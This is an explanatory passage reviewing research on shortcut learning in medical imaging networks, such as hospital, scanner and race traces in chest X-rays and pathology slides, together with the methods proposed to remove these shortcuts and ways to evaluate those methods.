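Methods for removing several shortcuts usually assume that researchers know the shortcuts beforehand or can find them with saliency maps, according to *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification and removal*. Neither assumption holds for a shortcut that nobody has identified and that covers the whole image.

The hospital an X-ray came from can leave such a trace. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital system, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 test images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. The metal side markers were a strong cue, but the network could identify the hospital without them. Its last convolutional layer represents the image as a seven-by-seven grid, and the researchers calculated its prediction from each cell alone. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of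 35.7 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify the hospital with a probability of at least 95%.

Each of these cells corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, but earlier layers mix in information from the surrounding area, so a cell over the lung may respond partly to a marker some distance away. The lung-masked COVID-19 images are more direct evidence that the trace extends into the lungs, because a classifier could still predict their source.

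A second network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, without a mistake in 6,254 test images. Zech and colleagues discovered only afterwards, by looking through the images by hand, that the emergency department's X-rays had distinctive text and inverted colours, with air appearing white. Masking the text would have left the inversion. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the inversion could help to predict it. Anyone who looked at the images could see the inversion, and subtler correlations are presumably harder to catch.

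A patient's race, which is not an artefact but can be a confounder, can also leave diffuse traces in an image. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race (Asian, Black or White). On chest X-rays from hospitals not used in training, the AUCs were at least 0.91, although radiologists generally believe that X-rays don't reveal race.

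The researchers then tried to destroy the information:

| Change to the chest X-rays | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Brightest areas, such as bone, flattened | about 0.95 |
| Resolution reduced to 160 by 160 pixels | above 0.95 |
| Areas highlighted by saliency maps covered | at least 0.67 |
| Noise added | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurred | 0.64 to 0.72 |

They also divided each image into nine parts. Removing any one part made little difference, and in most cases a single part worked almost as well as the whole image. Networks could recognise race from the lungs alone and did better with the lungs removed, but the complete image worked best. Networks trained on images put through a high-pass filter, which removes broad shapes and keeps fine texture, still performed well when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays.

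Gichoya and colleagues could not identify what the networks were using to predict race. Body mass index alone predicted it with an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached no more than 0.65. The result may not hold for every kind of image. In ultrasound videos of the heart, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted age and sex well but race much less accurately, and that their race predictions did not transfer well between institutions. Its experiments suggest that those networks inferred race from known confounders. Covering one region of a chest X-ray won't remove the cue, whether it is anatomy or something correlated with anatomy.

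Tissue slides have the same problem. Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue, and hospitals differ in how they prepare, stain and scan them. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) adds that surgical technique also varies. Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on many slides, which turns each image into a list of numbers that others can use to train classifiers. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten of these models and found that the hospital could be predicted from these numbers more accurately than the type of cancer or the tissue of origin. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports 93% to 99% accuracy in identifying the hospital for all but one model.

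The known artefact in these slides is colour, and the usual repair is to adjust every slide to a common colour standard. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* describes a later study in which Kömen and colleagues compared 20 foundation models, combining this adjustment with a statistical correction of the models' numerical outputs. The classifiers still did worse across hospitals. Models trained on more data tended to be more robust, but none was fully robust.

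Average scores can hide some of the problem. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) calculated whether biology or the confounder dominated for individual images. Every tile encoder tested (a model that processes a slide in small squares) had some images for which biology did not dominate, even when it dominated for most.

### Recognising a hospital and relying on it

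Researchers trained the recognisers only to identify the hospital, so these results don't prove that diagnostic models rely on it. Training encourages a diagnostic model to use the hospital only if the hospital helps to predict the diagnosis.

Zech and colleagues varied how well a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, with half of each set from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. In every set 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the cases were divided differently between the hospitals. They trained a network on each set, then tested it on other patients from the same two hospitals and on patients from Indiana.

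| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

In the balanced set, the images still came from two easily distinguished hospitals, but knowing the hospital gave no advantage, and the network scored about the same on both tests. As the hospitals' rates moved apart, the internal score rose and the score in Indiana fell. In the most unequal sets, sorting patients by hospital alone would give an internal AUC of 0.76. The hospital was probably just as recognisable in every set, so the higher internal scores are good evidence that the networks used it when it was useful.

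The losses in Indiana are less certain because it had so few pneumonia cases that the margins of error for the balanced and unbalanced networks overlap. Labelling could also account for some of the loss. Mount Sinai's labels counted pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility, so a network whose positives came almost entirely from there may have learned a looser definition of the disease. However, the network whose positives came almost entirely from NIH also did worse in Indiana than the balanced one.

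In pathology, classifiers' mistakes suggest that they use differences between hospitals, because random mistakes would not depend on which hospital a slide came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* found that when a classifier gave a slide the wrong cancer type, the error was attributable to images of other cancer types from the same hospital. For example, if hospital A supplies many slides of one cancer, a slide of a different cancer from hospital A may resemble them because of its staining.

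The evidence that models use race is less complete. Gichoya and colleagues say they did not establish new differences in how well models perform for different races, but they cite differences found in earlier studies to suggest that models appear to use their ability to recognise race. Those differences could have other causes, such as less accurate labels for one group. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment with skewed training data is better evidence that a network can use race, because the network's scores fell when race had coincided with heart failure in training. The experiment does not show how often this happens with ordinary hospital data.

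### Two explanations for the same data

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that no training method can guarantee to find the sign and ignore the trace from images and labels alone. Their example has two features and pools data from two sources, which could be two hospitals. The table shows how often each feature agrees with the label under two explanations of how the data arose.

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Pooled |
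|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A, feature 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Explanation A, feature 2 | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Explanation B, feature 1 | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Explanation B, feature 2 | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Under explanation A, feature 1 is stable and feature 2 is spurious. Under explanation B, the reverse is true. Whichever explanation is true, both features are right in 63.75% of the pooled cases, only feature 1 in 11.25%, only feature 2 in 21.25% and neither in 3.75%. A method that receives only the pooled data must therefore give the same answer under both explanations, and it will be wrong under one of them. As with the pictures of stars and moons, more data of the same kind would not help.

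Their theorem generalizes the example. Whenever a dataset merges several sources without recording which source each image came from, a different set of stable features, including at least one that is actually spurious, could have produced the same data. A method can still succeed if it makes an assumption that happens to be true, but nobody can confirm that assumption from the data.

Lin and colleagues demonstrated this with images of handwritten digits in two colours. In one version, the digit's shape was the stable feature and its colour was spurious, and in the other they swapped the roles. During testing, the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The table gives test accuracy:

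| Method | Shape stable | Colour stable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, which guesses the sources | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, with the sources recorded | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL first trains an ordinary model and then uses it to infer which images belong together, on the assumption that this model has learned the spurious feature. The assumption held when colour was spurious but failed when colour was stable. IRM (invariant risk minimisation), which looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every source, worked in both cases because the researchers had labelled each image with its source.

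A record of the source is not the only information that can help. Lin and colleagues show that other facts recorded with each image, such as when or where somebody took it, can take its place if they meet two conditions:

`H(Y | stable features, split) = H(Y | stable features)`

`H(Y | spurious feature, split) < H(Y | spurious feature)`

H is the lowest average loss that any predictor of the label Y could achieve from the information after the bar, and a split is a way of dividing the images into groups using the recorded facts. The first condition is that, for any split, knowing the group must not improve a predictor that already has the stable features. The second is that each spurious feature's link to the label must differ between groups in at least one split. Because of the first condition, the recorded facts cannot include the label itself or any direct cause or consequence of it, such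 as the treatment a patient received for the disease.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on photographs by training networks to recognise smiling in a collection where smiling correlated with gender. They gave the method no gender labels, but let it use up to seven other annotations, such as whether the person wore glasses. Accuracy under the worst test conditions was 48% for ordinary training, 48% with one annotation, 63% with four and 67% with all seven. IRM reached 75% using gender labels. The method's mathematical guarantee covers only feature selection and linear combinations of features, so it does not apply to networks like these.

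Hospital labels can fail the first condition if hospitals have different rates of disease. Suppose a sign is present in 80% of ill patients and absent in 80% of healthy ones. A patient with the sign has an 80% chance of disease at a hospital where half the patients are ill, but a 31% chance at one where a tenth are ill. Knowing the hospital therefore improves a prediction already based on the sign, and the method may reject a genuine sign as unstable. Equalising the rates first, as Zech and colleagues did in their balanced set, removes this difference.

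Shortcuts that come from common medical practice, such as chest drains, can fail the second condition because their link to the diagnosis may be the same at every hospital.

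## Training and checking models when the shortcut has no name

Images and labels alone can't reveal which features are spurious, so a training method that avoids a shortcut needs other information from its users, such as a label for the confounder on every image, a small set of clean images or a box around every lesion. The kind of information it needs largely determines whether it can help with a cue that nobody has noticed. Most of the evidence comes from cues that researchers labelled or planted themselves, and success with those doesn't guarantee success with an unknown one.

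### Separating a diagnosis from one named confounder

Müller and Berens compared several ways of making a network store the diagnosis and a known confounder separately. Their network turns each image into four numbers, then predicts the diagnosis from the first two (z1) and the confounder from the other two (z2). Nothing so far stops z1 from carrying information about the confounder as well, so most of the methods add a penalty to the loss:

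`E = L_prediction + λ * D(z1, z2)`

L_prediction is the average loss for the two predictions, and D measures how strongly z1 and z2 depend on each other.

One choice for D is distance correlation. For each pair of images in a batch, it compares their distance in z1 with their distance in z2. It is high if images that are close in z1 also tend to be close in z2, and it is zero only if z1 and z2 are independent.

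Another choice is mutual information, the amount that z1 reveals about z2. A method called MINE estimates it with a second network, which learns to tell genuine combinations of z1 and z2, both from the same image, from combinations shuffled between images. The second network gives each combination a score T, and the estimate is:

`MI = (average T, genuine) - ln(average e^T, shuffled)`

If this network can't distinguish the two kinds of combination, it gives them all the same score c, and the estimate is c − ln(e^c) = 0. The two networks take turns training, this one to improve the estimate and the other to lower it by changing its four numbers.

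The benchmark used handwritten digits and two medical collections. In chest X-rays from CheXpert, the diagnosis was fluid around the lungs (effusion) and the confounder was sex. In cross-sectional scans of the retina, the diagnosis was drusen (deposits beneath the retina) and the confounder was a filter that removed a narrow band of detail from the whole image. The filter imitates the diffuse traces that image acquisition can leave.

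Müller and Berens chose training images in which the confounder matched the diagnosis 95% of the time. In one test set they reversed the link, so the confounder matched the diagnosis only 5% of the time. The table gives the AUC for the diagnosis on the reversed test set, and how often a simple classifier could recover the confounder from z1 (50% is chance).

| Training | Effusion, AUC | Sex recovered | Drusen, AUC | Filter recovered |
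|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.46 | 85% | 0.74 | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 67% | 0.90 | 80% |
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 69% | 0.93 | 76% |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 76% | 0.88 | 77% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 54% | 0.98 | 55% |
| MINE | 0.85 | 52% | 0.97 | 53% |
| MMD and rebalancing | 0.77 | 60% | 0.93 | 96% |

On the X-rays, rebalancing produced nearly all of the improvement in AUC. Adding distance correlation raised the AUC by only 0.01, although it removed most of the remaining information about sex, so the network had evidently been encoding sex without relying on it much. The gain was larger on the retinal scans, but there the AUC of the rebalanced networks had a standard deviation of 0.09 across the five training runs. Müller and Berens conclude that the combination mitigates shortcuts better than rebalancing alone. Their evidence that it improves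 diagnostic accuracy comes mainly from the retinal scans.

Distance correlation without rebalancing barely helped on the X-rays, perhaps because it penalises even the ideal solution, in which z1 holds only the correct diagnosis and z2 only the patient's sex. These match in 95% of the training images, so z1 and z2 would still have a mutual information of 0.49, compared with 0.69 for two identical yes-or-no features. Rebalancing removes this link. However, MINE did well without rebalancing, so the link doesn't make every penalty ineffective.

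A simple explanation for the weak results of MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) is that it checks whether z1 and z2 have similar distributions, and variables with similar distributions can still depend on each other. If z2 were an exact copy of z1, the discrepancy would be zero even though z2 would depend entirely on z1. This explanation is simpler than the paper's suggestion that MMD is sensitive to how the features are distributed.

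The methods also differ in training time. On the X-rays, training took about two minutes with rebalancing, three with distance correlation added and 52 with MINE. The benefit depended on how strong the spurious link was. For digits, no method helped substantially until the confounder matched the label in more than 85% of training images, and for retinal scans the threshold was around 90%. On the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%.

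Every method in the benchmark needs every training image to be labelled for the confounder. Müller and Berens acknowledge that a model that loses one cue may shift to another, but their experiments don't test for this or include images from another hospital.

### Several named confounders at once

*MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) extends the mutual-information approach to several confounders. The network's representation has one part for the diagnosis and one for each confounder. The method joins the confounder parts and estimates a single mutual information between them and the diagnosis part, so adding a confounder takes little extra computing.

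Confounders such as sex are often easier to learn than a diagnosis and can dominate the training. To counter this, the method multiplies each task's loss L by a weight that depends on the average loss across tasks:

`weight = (L / average L)^α`

If the diagnosis has a loss of 0.6 and two confounders have losses of 0.15 each, the average is 0.3. With the initial exponents for the brain scans (α = 0.3 for the diagnosis and 0.8 for the confounders), the diagnosis gets a weight of 1.23 and each confounder 0.57. The exponent for the diagnosis also grows during training. A separate set of learned weights adjusts how much each confounder part contributes.

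In one experiment, the network sorted people into two age groups from a slice of a brain scan. The confounders were sex and the scan's source, which was one of two large population studies, one German and one British. In another, it detected effusion on CheXpert X-rays, with sex and age as confounders. Each confounder was linked to the main label in 90% of the training images. The table gives accuracy (%) on tests that kept, reversed or removed the links.

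| Task and training | Links kept | Links reversed | No links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain age, ordinary | 96.3 | 27.2 | 70.2 |
| Brain age, rebalancing | 91.8 | 81.9 | 87.3 |
| Brain age, MIMM-X | 84.2 | 82.8 | 82.6 |
| Effusion, ordinary | 82.6 | 42.6 | 64.0 |
| Effusion, rebalancing | 77.7 | 70.3 | 76.4 |
| Effusion, MIMM-X | 86.3 | 70.4 | 76.5 |

Fay and colleagues consider MIMM-X the best at generalising from the brain scans because its accuracy fell least when the links reversed, but its accuracy also started lower. On the reversed test, it classified about five more of the 538 scans correctly than rebalancing did. When the links were absent, rebalancing was almost five percentage points more accurate. MIMM-X's clearer advantage is that it doesn't enlarge the training set, which rebalancing more than tripled. But without the two kinds of weights, MIMM-X's accuracy on the reversed brain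 test was 54.0%, close to guessing.

In a last experiment, closer to ordinary clinical data, the researchers created an artificial link only between effusion and sex, and left age and other lung diseases at their natural frequencies. MIMM-X reached 70.2% on the reversed test, against 69.4% for rebalancing and 57.4% for ordinary training. However, the method still received labels for all three confounders. Withholding the age labels would have shown how it handles an unlabelled confounder. The test data also came from the same sources as the training data, so the results don't show how well the method works at a new hospital.

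### A teacher trained on cleaner images

In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh present a method that doesn't need a confounder label on every image. A team hand-picks a small set of images without the shortcut and trains a teacher network on them. The teacher then guides a student network as it learns from the much larger set that still contains the shortcut.

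The guidance applies inside the network as well as at its output. As in Pedersen and colleagues' study of MedCLIP, small classifiers, or probes, predict the diagnosis at several layers of both networks. The teacher and its probes stay fixed. The student trains on:

`E = L_prediction + sum over layers of KL(student || teacher)`

KL divergence measures how far the student's predicted probabilities are from the teacher's for the same image. Suppose a probe on the teacher gives a 60% probability of disease. If the student's probe gives 99% because the student relies on an easy cue, the divergence is 0.46. If it gives 65%, the divergence is 0.005. After each pass through the data, the researchers freeze the student, refit its probes and continue training.

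The reason for working inside the network came from another experiment, in which Boland and colleagues planted cues in CheXpert images of collapsed lungs and compared each layer's confidence with that of a network trained on the original images. Faint noise over the whole image made the network overconfident from the earliest layers, while a small square made it overconfident only in later ones. This is probably because noise is a simple pattern that takes little processing to detect. On test images with the noise, the student had an AUC of 0.61 when it matched the teacher only at the final output, and 0.69 when it also matched the teacher inside the network.

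In the main experiments, the student's training images contained a planted cue that coincided perfectly with the label. The teacher learned from a fifth of the original training data, without the cue. External tests used chest X-rays from MIMIC, collected at another hospital, and photographs from the skin collection Fitzpatrick17k. The table gives the AUCs.

| Planted cue | MIMIC, ordinary | MIMIC, student | Skin, ordinary | Skin, student |
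|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.461 | 0.733 | 0.645 | 0.727 |
| Square, fixed place | 0.548 | 0.759 | 0.557 | 0.697 |
| Square, random place | 0.688 | 0.763 | 0.556 | 0.666 |

A network trained entirely on images without the planted cue scored 0.737 on MIMIC and 0.677 on the skin photographs, so the student recovered essentially all the performance lost to the cue. The skin test had only 138 images, so small differences in its scores are unreliable. The paper's tables omit the teacher's scores, so it isn't clear how much the student gained from the larger dataset.

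"Clean" in this experiment means free of the planted cue. CheXpert's images of collapsed lungs still contain the chest drains that Boland and colleagues mention as a typical shortcut, and the teacher, the student and the comparison network all learned from CheXpert. Testing on MIMIC would not reveal reliance on drains if its patients have them too. The results show that a good teacher can remove a severe artificial shortcut, but not whether the student still relies on natural ones.

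An unidentified cue could easily get into the teacher's images too. To simulate this, the researchers put the cue in 5%, 10% or 15% of the teacher's positive images and none of its negative ones. The randomly placed square did little harm even at 15%, but the noise and the fixed square noticeably reduced the student's performance at 5%. This is discouraging for diffuse traces because they are hard to find when cleaning a dataset, and the student picked them up from a teacher with very few contaminated images.

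A teacher model trained on another hospital's images might avoid some of these traces, because it wouldn't have learned the link between the student's scanners and the diagnosis. Boland and colleagues trained teachers on MIMIC and students on CheXpert, and the method still reduced reliance on planted cues, although it needed more teacher images. They didn't test it on a real hospital trace, which would be the more interesting use.

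### Showing the network where the disease is

A team can draw boxes around lesions without knowing which shortcuts a model might learn. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested the value of such boxes in *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis*. They collected 34,501 chest X-rays from one institution, and radiologists marked nine kinds of abnormality on them. One network, CheXNet, was trained only on whether each abnormality was present. The other, CheXDet, was trained to draw boxes around suspicious areas and give each box a probability. Its score for the whole image is the highest probability of any box.

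A detector trained with boxes around lesions can't learn to locate them from a text marker in the corner alone, and the same is true of training with Rueckel and colleagues' annotations of collapsed lungs. Traces spread across the whole image also give little help in telling a lesion from the rest of that image. They could still lead the detector to give higher probabilities to every suspicious area in images from one hospital, so boxes don't exclude shortcuts entirely.

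When CheXNet and CheXDet each had at least 40% of the training data, their internal scores did not differ significantly, but their external scores often did. The table gives AUCs for CheXNet, for CheXNet with 179,919 extra X-rays from CheXpert, and for CheXDet. NIH-Google is a relabelled part of ChestX-ray14.

| Finding and external collection | Image labels | More images | Lesion boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
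| Fracture, NIH-Google | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Fracture, PadChest | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Nodule, PadChest | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Mass, PadChest | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Pneumonia, PadChest | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Collapsed lung, PadChest | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Enlarged heart, PadChest | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Effusion, PadChest | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

CheXNet's AUC for fractures fell from 0.93 on internal images to 0.51 and 0.55 on external ones, so it had lost nearly all its ability to recognise them. Training with boxes restored much of that ability, and CheXDet scored 0.74 for fractures on PadChest even with a fifth of the training images. Adding a second hospital's images with ordinary labels did not have the same effect.

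This is the best external evidence in this section, because nobody planted the shortcuts or told the network about them. But the comparison isn't clean, because CheXDet used a different architecture and larger images (768 pixels wide instead of 512), which could help it find small fractures and nodules. The two networks scored similarly on internal images, which suggests that resolution isn't the whole explanation, unless CheXNet used shortcuts to compensate for what it missed. Luo and colleagues believe that CheXDet also learned some shortcuts, because it too did worse on external images.

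The external scores may have improved for reasons other than better attention to the lesion. Luo and colleagues compared CheXDet's boxes with boxes drawn around the brightest parts of CheXNet's heatmaps. For an enlarged heart, the localisation score on NIH images was 0.79 for CheXDet and 0.08 for CheXNet, yet both had an AUC of 0.91 on PadChest. The scoring partly explains the localisation gap. A predicted box had to overlap the true one by more than half, so a network could fail the test while using good evidence. CheXNet's heatmap, for example, might highlight only the left side of the heart.

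Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) examined the link between attention and generalisation in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They gave networks masks of the important regions during training only. The masks improved generalisation when the test images differed from the training images, but networks whose saliency maps moved closer to the expert's regions did not reliably generalise better. They suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always have a location in the image. Blur or scanner noise, for example, would not have one. A team can therefore have good reason to train with masks, but a heatmap centred on the lesion is poor evidence that the training worked.

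### Adding a disease to a healthy X-ray

A team can change one thing in an image and see how the prediction changes, instead of looking at which parts of the image the model attends to. Cooke, Jung and colleagues developed *RoentMod*, the X-ray editor mentioned earlier, for this purpose. It combines a generator of synthetic chest X-rays with a general image-editing model and follows typed instructions. A radiologist and a radiology resident judged about 93% of 800 edited images realistic. They saw no unedited images for comparison, which the researchers acknowledge may have inflated that figure.

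For the stress test, Cooke and colleagues added one of six findings to X-rays that showed no disease, then ran four existing diagnostic models on the original and altered images. They expressed each prediction as a percentile of the model's usual predictions. Adding a lung mass raised the Ark+ model's predictions for all the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. They reported that Ark+ still showed the least shortcut learning of the four models.

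Some of these changes may come from the editor. It enlarged the heart in 35% to 50% of images when this wasn't requested, and in 92% when the request was for fluid within the lungs (oedema), so a model that predicts an enlarged heart in those images is correct. The editor may also leave traces that people can't see. Running healthy X-rays through it with a request for no disease would show how much editing alone changes the predictions.

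The researchers then trained a network on real NIH X-rays and 136,000 synthetic ones, and compared it with an existing network trained only on real NIH images. On held-out NIH images, the new network's AUCs for the six findings were 3 to 19 points higher, on a scale of 100. On PadChest, five were 1 to 11 points higher and the one for lung masses was a point lower. On CheXpert, the AUCs for all five findings tested were 1 to 7 points higher.

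The synthetic images also supplied examples of rare diseases, which could explain some or all of these gains. The NIH collection contained only 268 usable X-rays labelled with oedema and 191 with hernia, while the synthetic set had about 16,000 made for each. These two findings showed the largest gains on NIH images, as one would expect if the network had mainly needed more examples. Training another network on the same number of synthetic images, but with the diseases combined as they are in real patients, would help to separate the effect of extra examples from that of removing shortcuts.

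The repair also created a fault. Each edit was meant to add only one finding, and the retrained network tended to underpredict a finding when another was present. This happened even though the training labels accounted for findings that the editor tended to add alongside the intended one. The fault could matter a great deal, since a patient with heart failure may have an enlarged heart, oedema and effusion at once. Cooke and colleagues propose adding several findings to the same image or recalibrating the network.

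This kind of test doesn't require shortcut labels on the training images, but somebody has to think of the change to make. A generator that accepts disease names can expose false links between diseases, but users can't prompt it to add a scanner trace that has no name.

### Explanations when nobody knows what to look for

Explanation methods might help users find a shortcut nobody has named, because they show what influenced a prediction and so could reveal an unexpected cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added chosen artefacts to real images, trained models that verifiably relied on them, and then assessed the explanations as if the user did not know which artefact to look for.

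They tested three kinds of explanation: feature attribution, which includes saliency maps; concept activation, which measures how strongly a concept, such as stripes, affects the prediction; and training point ranking, which lists the training images that influenced the prediction most. All three were ineffective when the user didn't know the artefact, especially when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attribution also indicated reliance on an artefact in models that did not use it.

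These failures are understandable. To measure the effect of a concept, a user normally has to supply examples of it, so they must already suspect that it matters. A list of influential training images helps only if somebody notices what they have in common. A saliency map can point to a region but doesn't show whether the network is responding to its shape, texture or noise. *RoentMod* also cites studies in which saliency maps stayed nearly the same after researchers replaced a network's parameters with random values. Those maps must have depended more on the image than on what the network had learned.

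*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, claiming in its subtitle that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It evaluates explanation methods by comparing their output for models that learned a spurious signal with their output for models that did not, and its scores can be compared across types of explanation. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because an explanation can contain a difference that a computer can measure but a person cannot interpret. This success would be hard to use in practice, because a developer who has not identified the shortcut has no shortcut-free model to compare with.

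Saliency maps did help with COVID-19 X-rays. They highlighted side markers, and DeGrave and colleagues confirmed the suspected shortcut by swapping the markers. Explanations like these can suggest what to test when the cue is visible and confined to one place. If they show nothing suspicious, that is no reason to believe the model is free of shortcuts.

### What to measure before and after a repair

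Before repairing a model, a team can check whether its methods would detect a shortcut. It can add slight blur to most of the diseased images in a copy of the training data, then train one model on that copy and another on the originals. The team then gives explanations of both models to colleagues who don't know what was done. If the colleagues can't tell which model uses the blur, their failure to find a problem in the real model is little evidence that it has none. This test applies Adebayo and colleagues' design to the team's own data.

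The next measurement needs at least two recorded attributes, for example a text marker and the scanner. The team gives the repair method only the marker labels and keeps the scanner labels for testing. It then builds two test sets, one with the marker's link to the diagnosis reversed and one with the scanner's, and scores the model on both before and after the repair. If the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.80 on the first set but falls from 0.75 to 0.65 on the second, the repair has made the model more dependent on the scanner. Neither Müller and Berens nor Fay and colleagues withheld a confounder in this way, although their datasets would have allowed it.

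Tests at other hospitals should report more than the AUC. Boland and colleagues also report the difference in sensitivity between patients whose cue matches the link between cue and diagnosis in the training data and patients whose cue contradicts it. With planted noise on CheXpert, that difference was 1.0 after ordinary training, the largest possible, and 0.38 for the student. A network trained without the noise still had a difference of 0.13, so where possible the baseline should be such a network rather than zero.

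Probes on the layers could help the team decide where to look next. If the repaired model becomes confident in much earlier layers than a model trained on the curated images, the team could reasonably suspect a diffuse cue and test for it by adding blur or noise. The evidence for this pattern comes from experiments with planted cues in convolutional networks, and Boland and colleagues say it has yet to be established for transformers.

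A team should also check whether the repair did harm. For a chest X-ray model, it can compare sensitivity for effusion before and after the repair, in patients with and without an enlarged heart. A drop among patients with an enlarged heart could easily go unnoticed in the overall AUC, and *RoentMod*'s retrained network shows that a repair can cause such a drop. Real patients with both conditions are the best test, because the edited images in that study never deliberately combined two diseases.
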